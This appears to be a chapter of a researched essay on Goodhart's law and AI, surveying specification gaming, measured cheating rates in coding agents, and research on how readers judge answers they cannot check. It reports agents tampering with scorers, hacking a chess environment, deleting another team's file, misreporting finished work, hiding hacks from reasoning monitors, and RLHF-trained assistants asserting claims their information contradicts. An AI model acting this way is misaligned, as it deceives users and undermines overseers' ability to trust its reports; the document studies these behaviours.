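The reward didn't include progress around the course. Points are a fair proxy for progress when a human plays, because someone trying to win the race passes the targets on the way. The agent had no such goal, so its points were not a reliable measure of progress. The score for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system had a similar omission.

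Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of such cases in 2018 under the name *specification gaming*, and it had about 60 entries by 2020. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent turned the red brick upside down instead of stacking it. Forgepoint, an investment firm, retells two similar cases from before the era of language models. A Tetris program paused the game forever rather than lose, and a simulated creature meant to evolve a way of running grew very tall and fell over, which counted as moving fast.

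Another entry on Krakovna's list is closer to the problem with written answers. People watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The reward was based on the viewers' impression, so the agent could earn it without grasping anything, even though the reward contained no coding error.

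Most of these failures are easy to fix once someone notices them. A designer can reward the boat for passing checkpoints, or check which way up the brick is. The cases show how easily a program can exploit a gap in its reward, but not how common such gaps are.

### Measured rates in current agents

A coding agent is a language model that can open and edit files and run commands over many steps. Developers often score its work with automated tests, which the agent may be able to read or change. Researchers can then count how often it cheats.

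In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the comparison uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

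| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the best models doesn't mean much. But the difference between 4% and 60% is far too big to be due to chance. Models from the same company also differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as any Gemini 4 model in the comparison.

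Cheating rates depend on the task as well as the model. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks. It found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broad set of software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research problems. One likely reason for the difference is that in the research problems o3 could see the code that calculated its score. METR also found that models disavowed the cheating strategies when asked about them, so, unlike the boat's behaviour, theirs can't be explained by ignorance of what the user wanted.

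Cheating is even more common when an honest attempt has no chance of success. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI systems, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs and won no games fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

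Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini applied the same idea to coding in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass counts as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. The measurement is clean because nobody has to judge whether the model cheated. But it is narrower than Gray Swan's, because it only tests what a model does when cheating is the only way to raise its score.

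Instructions sometimes reduce cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, a strict prompt that told the model to stop if a test contradicted the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on another set of tasks from around 90% of runs to 1%. But a table in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 80% with a task's original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer likely intended. Perhaps the strict prompt worked because it gave the model the option of stopping, whereas a general request to play fair leaves it with the same task and the same score to reach.

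A model's cheating rate can also vary widely with what it has just read about other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and among those who had seen an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. There, the cheating rate was 70% if the agents had earlier seen a cheat accepted, and 32% if they had seen nothing.

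These figures all come from tests, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked at 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent asked to convert a set of tests to a new format removed a failing test, then sent the user a tidy summary with a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". The user's proxy for finished work was the agent's own report, which made the work look better than it was.

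Any of these rates may be too low, because undetected cheating isn't counted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants detectable loopholes in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent has used one. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, built a tool to search records of its past tests for cheating. Its account, published by its parent standards agency, NIST, says to treat the figures as detections rather than as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". People checked each reported case of successful cheating, which guards against false alarms but not against missed cases.

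### When a penalty fell on the reasoning

Gray Swan and METR tested finished models, so their figures don't show how cheating changes during optimisation. Google accidentally measured something closer to this.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. They then use the absence of suspicious remarks as a proxy for the absence of shortcuts. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the result, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that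 went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. The hacks it didn't mention therefore roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while those a reader could catch fell by only about a tenth. Someone who judged by the vocabulary alone would have thought that cheating had more than halved.

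In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, since ordinary training on a score with loopholes can also teach a model to use them. In the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

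This could have happened without the model planning to conceal anything, because training made outputs with fewer telltale words more likely, and leaving out those words is an easier change than giving up the shortcut.

### Selected failures and missing denominators

Much of the evidence for Goodhart's law comes from collections that people assemble by looking for failures. Krakovna's, for example, leaves out agents that learned their task properly. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking. According to the site, these are reports rather than verified events. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 entries. Such collections show what gaming looks like, but they can't be used to calculate how often it happens because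 they don't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Headlines can also leave out how often models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in tests on cybersecurity tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models cheated and most did not admit it when asked. The headline would be true whether each model cheated in one run in a thousand or in most runs.

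Researchers also choose which settings to test, and they had reason to look at Chicago and at English hospitals, where the stakes were high and the people under pressure could influence the records. Palisade's chess match and *ImpossibleBench* leave no honest way to win. Rates from such settings are a poor guide to how often a typical target is gamed. Zhang's 2% for real coding sessions is probably a better guide to everyday use, although it counts only severe cases. Successful gaming also tends to go unnoticed, which biases measured rates downward. Two economists detected the cheating by Chicago teachers because they had every pupil's answers to every question, and most institutions don't keep such detailed records.

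Selection bias can't explain all of these results, though. Gray Swan ran the same scenarios on every model and counted the honest runs too, and the worst models cheated in more than half of their runs. Jacob and Levitt searched a whole school system for cheating rather than starting from known scandals.

These counts don't support a law that applies with equal force everywhere. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, come close to proposing one. They argue that any practical score compresses many human aims into a single number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same mark, and that strong optimisation will find whichever is easier to produce. They describe reward hacking as the "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". The first part of the argument is hard to dispute, since no score captures everything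 people want. But a model may not use a loophole that is available to it. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both come from companies that rely on imperfect scores in training, and their measured rates of cheating differ by a factor of almost 80. Gray Swan's comparison can't identify which differences in training, capability or safeguards account for the gap, but it shows that high rates of cheating are not inevitable in current models.

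In general, gaming is common when the people or models under pressure can affect the score directly and doing the job properly is difficult. Chicago's teachers had the answer sheets, ambulance services recorded their own times, and o3 cheated far more when it could see how METR calculated its score. Gaming is less common when they can't alter the record or when honest work is rewarded about as well. Even when people game a target, the outcome may still be better than it was before the target, as with English waiting times.

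By that standard, text scored on a reader's approval is vulnerable to gaming. The writer controls everything the reader sees, and a reader who can't check the facts has nothing like Chicago's retest.

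## What readers go by when they cannot check an answer

A reader who can't check an answer still has to decide whether to believe it, often judging mainly by how it is written. A smooth, confident answer with plenty of detail and technical vocabulary seems more likely to be right than one that is short, hesitant and full of spelling mistakes.

When readers cannot check an answer, they go by features that psychologists call *peripheral cues*. The term comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. In this model, people take the *central route* when they weigh the arguments and the *peripheral route* when they go by cues. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) points out that people looking up a medical question are likely to take the peripheral route, because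 the answer matters to them but they have little ability to judge it. One of the best-studied cues is *fluency*, which is how easily someone takes in a message. Simpler words and larger type make a text more fluent, and people tend to find fluent text more credible.

Going by cues is reasonable most of the time, because nobody can check everything and people who know a subject usually find it easier to write about it clearly and in detail. But this only works while the cue and the knowledge go together. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how assertive a language model's explanations sounded with the model's internal certainty. The correlation was only 0.064, so a confident tone is a very poor guide to how sure the model is. Rewarding that tone could weaken the link further, through causal Goodhart.

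### Planted errors and confident wording

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers to 40 general questions to see how much weight readers give to correctness. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer and corrected them by hand where necessary. Some versions had minor factual errors, such as a made-up name, and some had major ones. For example, an answer on how to deal with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a combination of yoga and flute-playing. Other versions had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

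Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings. As in chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other. Full-length correct answers were rated highest, but the ratings imply that they would beat full-length answers with major errors only 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Full-length answers with major errors would beat short correct ones 58% of the time.

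A second group of 20 raters, all with at least a master's degree, did much better. Based on their ratings, the correct answer would beat the one with major errors 83% of the time at full length, and 69% of the time if the correct answer was short and the other long. These figures are rougher because the group judged only 200 pairs. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, so the group probably did better because they read more carefully.

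In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers by telling language models to respond either cautiously or with authority. They hid this instruction from the crowd workers who marked the errors, and also checked a sample of the answers carefully themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
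|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers put the three styles in exactly the wrong order, although their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A developer who chose the style with the fewest reported errors would get about twice as many real errors as with the cautious style. The cautious answers differed in length as well as tone. They tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

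Another group of crowd workers gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Longer answers scored better until they became repetitive. Assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68, though some of that may be because better answers also sound more assertive.

First impressions seem to affect how raters mark even specific errors. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters marked it as less factual as well as irrelevant, even though the mismatch doesn't make its statements false.

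Style can sometimes help readers judge accuracy. Answers in complex language had somewhat fewer factual errors than answers in simple language (18.6% against 25%), so a reader who trusted technical vocabulary would have done slightly better than one who ignored it.

### Answers that sound like conversation

Chatbots seem to be talking to the reader, a cue that an encyclopedia doesn't provide. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this cue in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants got the same information whether it came as an encyclopedia entry, as a chatbot reply that typed itself out, or in the voice of a spoken assistant. Half of the passages contained factual mistakes or contradicted themselves.

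In both experiments, people told accurate passages from inaccurate ones better with the encyclopedia entry than with the voice assistant. The encyclopedia's advantage over the typed chatbot was clear only in the second experiment. Whether the source had a familiar brand name made no difference. Participants found the typed replies about as easy to read as the encyclopedia, but had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being. The effect of the chat format therefore probably has more to do with social habits than with ease of reading.

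A conversational format may make false claims in particular seem more credible. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero gave 405 people two true and two false health texts, laid out as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, the false texts averaged 2.17 as articles, 2.56 as ChatGPT conversations and 2.83 as forum posts. The true texts averaged between 3.09 and 3.20 in every format. The forum result suggests that conversation matters more than whether AI is involved, although the forum posts also had a username that hinted at medical expertise.

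In *Chat but Verify*, a Penn State experiment by Liao and Sundar, 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave everyone misinformation, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even for claims as absurd as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers' explanation is that a chatty style suppresses people's usual sense that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the style would have raised trust in correct answers just as much.

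The assistant also came with different ways to verify its claims. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that a small warning icon did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check. Nearly half of those who had the option verified the information. Where clicking was voluntary, the people who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with.

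Most people who use a chatbot could check its answers with a search engine, but they may not do so. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. How much they checked depended more on how far they already trusted chatbots than on the answers themselves. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

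### Advisors with a track record

Someone who uses the same chatbot repeatedly can also go by its track record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people do this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard enough that average accuracy in the first two experiments was 49%, about the same as guessing.

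Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model told to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, whether true or false. Over the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI advisor's answer, grouped by the advisor's record in the first four conversations.

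| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Average confidence in first answer | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied much more on an advisor that had been right. Without this feedback, the advisor's track record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% in favour of the worse advisor in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance.

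The third experiment was the hardest test for the advisors because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. So the 67% is the share of people whom a previously reliable advisor talked out of a correct answer. They had sensibly learned to trust the advisor, which made them easier to mislead.

In the third experiment, participants who got only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer without reasons switched 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. In the fourth, some participants had a human advisor instead. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI advisors 83% of the time and with the human ones 65%. The AI advisors did just as well in the first conversation, before they had any track record, which suggests that people start with high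 trust and lose it only when they see mistakes.

People did show some resistance to false claims. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the advisor's record couldn't distort the comparison, and found that AI advisors succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confidently right were hard to persuade. It didn't appear with the one-line hints, so people may need to hear a false argument before they can find fault with it. But participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

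The researchers also labelled the advisors' strategies. Flattery had the most consistent association with success. If an AI advisor flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. Appeals to authority were associated with failure, but that association disappeared after accounting for the other strategies. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

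An ordinary chatbot's mistakes would probably convince people less often than these advisors did, because the advisors were told to persuade and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Most participants were also students at a single American university.

### Are people really so gullible?

Some researchers think that people are much harder to fool than such experiments suggest. *Epistemic Vigilance* argues that humans depend so heavily on communication that they must have mental mechanisms to protect them from misinformation. In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier similarly argues that people consider whether a speaker has their interests at heart and whether they could hold the speaker to account, and that they reject most harmful claims. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but questions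 Mercier's further claim that deception is therefore relatively rare and unsuccessful.

Several findings support Mercier. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, in which people were more likely to reject true information than to accept false information. In their own experiment, people rated the true texts above the false ones in every format. Wu and Aji's crowd workers ranked the correct answers first, though only narrowly. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned from feedback.

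Being equally sceptical of every answer doesn't make readers' approval a better proxy for truth. A reader who takes a point off every answer still ranks them in the same order. Approval is a better proxy when the gap between the ratings of true and false answers is wider. In the Polish health experiment, that gap was 1.0 for articles and 0.5 for ChatGPT conversations.

The mechanisms that Mercier describes also depend on what the listener knows, for example about the subject or the speaker's motives. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and the truth advantage was close to zero for people who were unsure of their answer. Motives are hard to judge too. Participants who had feedback on an advisor that was always wrong knew that it was unreliable, but they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. Readers could therefore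 be poor judges of a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject, although Mercier may well be right about conversations between neighbours.

### Which errors approval catches

Readers' approval is a better proxy for some kinds of correctness than for others. Readers are good at catching faults they can see on the page, such as a refusal or an answer to the wrong question. They also catch many claims that contradict what they know well. They are much worse at catching a plausible error in a subject they don't know, such as a wrong dose of a heart drug, especially if the answer sounds confident.

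Selecting answers for approval should remove visible faults first. Once those are rare, differences in approval will come more from style, and further selection will improve accuracy less.

Readers can also give good answers low ratings. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the researchers found the fewest factual errors in the cautious answers, but the crowd workers gave those answers the lowest quality scores. Some of the low scores were deserved, because many of the cautious answers were refusals. But training a model on such scores could make it less likely to express doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

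The timing of the rating probably also matters. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments became better judges of an advisor when they learned the right answer soon afterwards. A thumbs-down from someone who has just seen the code fail is better evidence about correctness than a thumbs-up from someone who has only read it.

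## Whether text can convince without understanding behind it

If judges go by tone, length and vocabulary, they may approve of an answer whose writer doesn't understand the subject. Some critics of language models go further and conclude that a model's convincing answers are no sign that it understands anything. Their argument has three steps:

1. Judges score text partly by surface features, such as fluency, confidence and technical vocabulary.
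2. A person or a program can produce those features without any grasp of the subject.
3. A high score is therefore no evidence of understanding.

People disagree about what understanding is, but a working definition is enough for most of the evidence: someone understands a subject to the extent that they can apply it correctly to cases they haven't met before.

The first two steps have good support, but the conclusion is too strong. They show only that a high score doesn't *prove* understanding. Suppose half the systems a judge meets understand the subject. Systems that understand it pass the judge's test 90% of the time, and the others pass 30% of the time. A system that passes then has a 75% chance of understanding the subject, so a pass is decent evidence. If developers train the systems that don't understand until they pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the chance of understanding only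 from 50% to 53%. The strength of a high score as evidence depends on how often systems without understanding can get one, and optimisation can raise that rate.

### A therapist and some computer science papers

The best-known program of this kind is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT and described in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged the user's words into a reply, so "I am unhappy" might produce a question about how long the user had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". It held no information about unhappiness. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

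Much of ELIZA's effect came from its role as a therapist, who can answer a question with another question without seeming ignorant. ELIZA does worse with people who are trying to work out whether it is a program. In a Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program and then decided which was the person. Judges picked ELIZA 23% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. ELIZA supports the second step of the argument, since it seemed attentive without understanding anything. But it made hardly any claims, so it couldn't convince anyone that a claim was correct.

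SCIgen, a program that three MIT students released in 2005, fills in templates with computer science jargon, invented graphs and references to produce a complete research paper. A conference accepted one of its papers, though only as a "non-reviewed" contribution. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 papers from their conference proceedings after Cyril Labbé, a French computer scientist, identified them as generated by SCIgen.

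These papers looked like research but had no content. A computer scientist can tell they are nonsense after reading a paragraph or two, so most likely nobody at these conferences read them properly. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence about what convinces an attentive reader.

### The Dr Fox lecture

A famous lecture from the early 1970s seems to show attentive, educated listeners being convinced by nonsense. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Fox, an expert in his field, and had him speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that the actor knew nothing about the subject and that his talk consisted of double talk, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant jokes. He gave it three times, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists,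 social workers, educators and administrators, and took questions for half an hour after each talk. The listeners rated the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

The questionnaire in the 1973 paper couldn't establish the paper's conclusion that satisfied students may have only an illusion of having learned. A forum thread called *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* reproduces the items, which include whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and put his material across in an interesting way. A listener could honestly say yes to all of these after an hour of entertaining nonsense. Some written comments, such as one calling the talk "too intellectual", also suggest that listeners were lost.

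A year later, Ware himself acknowledged in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) that nobody had tested the original listeners or asked them how much they had learned. He and Williams hired the same actor to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, each making 26, 14 or 4 substantive points in either a lively or a flat style. They showed each lecture to a different group of students, 207 in all, who rated it and took a 26-question test.

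| Points in the lecture | Rating, lively | Rating, flat | Test score, lively | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, the ratings barely depended on how much the lecture contained, although the test scores did. This supports the first step of the argument better than the original lecture did. But the lively style also raised test scores, and students who heard 4 points from an entertaining speaker did as well as those who heard 26 from a dull one. Ware and Williams weren't sure whether students who heard the lively speaker had learned more or just tried harder on the test.

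Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students and asked the missing question of whether they had learned anything. The students again rated the lecture favourably, but almost all of them said they hadn't learned anything. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, the ratings stayed favourable when Peer and Babad dropped the flattering introduction, warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement, or used a class that had studied game theory.

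The students liked Dr Fox, but that doesn't mean he convinced them. A developer who trained a model on ratings like theirs would still get text like Dr Fox's lecture, because the students expressed their doubts only when asked about them.

Armstrong looked for a similar effect in writing. He took the concluding sections of four management papers and wrote an easier version of each, and a harder version of two, keeping the content the same. He then asked 32 management academics to rate the competence of the research. They gave the easy versions lower ratings. For one paper, the average was 2.9 out of 7 for the easy version and 4.6 for the original. This seems to conflict with the finding that people trust fluent text more. Academics may expect serious research to be hard to read. But the harder versions did no better than the originals, and Armstrong calls the support for the effect modest.

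### Gibberish with top marks

Automated essay graders are the clearest case of a judge that scores surface features. Ellis Page, who developed the first one in the 1960s, was open about this. He called the qualities he wanted to measure "trins" and the features his program measured in their place "proxes". For example, the proportion of uncommon words was a prox for good word choice.

The testing company ETS uses a program called e-rater to score essays in the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for postgraduate applicants. E-rater was fitted to human scores, and its measures included essay length, word length and word rarity. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes an attempt to exploit this kind of scoring. In 2014, over four weekly meetings, Perelman and three undergraduates built a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical gibberish,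 full of long and rare words. They tested it on four graders, including e-rater.

Perelman submitted 38 essays to a practice website for the exam, and all scored between 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. Sixteen got the top score, and all but two of those were between 950 and 999 words long. One top-scoring essay contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." By contrast, an advocate of automated grading reported that several early graders gave Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which is 271 words long, only 2s and 3s.

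The BABEL program has no grasp of any subject, but an automated grader still gave its essays full marks. Human readers easily see that the essays are nonsense, as ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor note in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). They trained a detector that separated BABEL essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. On 434,656 real exam submissions, it flagged only 76, all of which human graders had already given the lowest score or declared impossible to score.

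Perelman replies that no student could run BABEL in an exam hall. But students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he doubts that the detector would catch them. The newer version of e-rater also gave many of the flagged essays middling or high scores. In an earlier study, though, ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and the score stayed the same for 80 to 90% of the essays. A little padding therefore has less effect than BABEL's wholesale padding, though a student could go well beyond 5%.

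### Searle's room and the octopus

ELIZA and BABEL stop being convincing once someone looks closely. Philosophers have asked whether a system could remain convincing under any scrutiny and still lack understanding.

John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, is the classic thought experiment about convincing text produced without understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match their shapes with other shapes, which he passes back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle argues that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, and that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer running one has nothing that the man lacks.

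The usual objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the objection reply that he would then be hosting a second system whose understanding he couldn't access. Neither side has a test that would settle the matter, because both agree about everything the room would output.

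Searle's Chinese room argument has little bearing on whether convincing answers are correct. A patient who asked the room about the dose of a heart drug would get the right answer. The argument is about what understanding consists of, and Searle would reject a working definition of it based on performance.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more testable claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate by them. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small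 talk, but then the islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

Unlike Searle's room, the octopus eventually reveals its lack of understanding. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears and can handle most variations on the question. One response is that the octopus would do better than Bender and Koller assumed, because an enormous number of messages about sticks contains a lot of information about sticks. Another is that current models are no longer comparable to the octopus, because developers also train them on images and the results of running code. A defender can still say that giving advice about bears isn't the same as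 understanding them, but this is Searle's argument, and it no longer predicts any failure.

### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit* (1986), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, but a bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't need to know the truth to do so, even if they happen to know it. Some of what they say may well be true.

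In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguish *hard* bullshit, where the speaker tries to mislead the audience about what they are up to, from *soft* bullshit, where the speaker is indifferent to truth but has no hidden agenda. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it is designed to produce text that resembles what people write. That description of its design fits pretraining reasonably well, but it fits later training less well, since developers also reward correct answers.

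Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into something measurable. For each of a set of statements, they recorded the model's *belief* $p$, the probability it gave to the statement when they asked a multiple-choice question, and its *claim* $y$, which is 1 if it told the user that the statement was true and 0 if not. The *Bullshit Index* is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

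where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a sales assistant gives a 90% probability to half of the claims about its products and 10% to the rest. If it asserts only the first half, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts only the second half, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0, since a consistent liar isn't indifferent. If it asserts 90% of the likely claims and 80% of the unlikely ones, the correlation is only 0.14 and the index is 0.86.

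In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated shopper asks an AI assistant for a product with a particular feature. The assistant has private information about the cheapest product, which may show that the product has the feature, show that the product lacks it, or leave the question open. They compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant told the shopper that the product had the feature.

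| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so the assistant's claims matched its information in about 71% of cases before training and 44% after it. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

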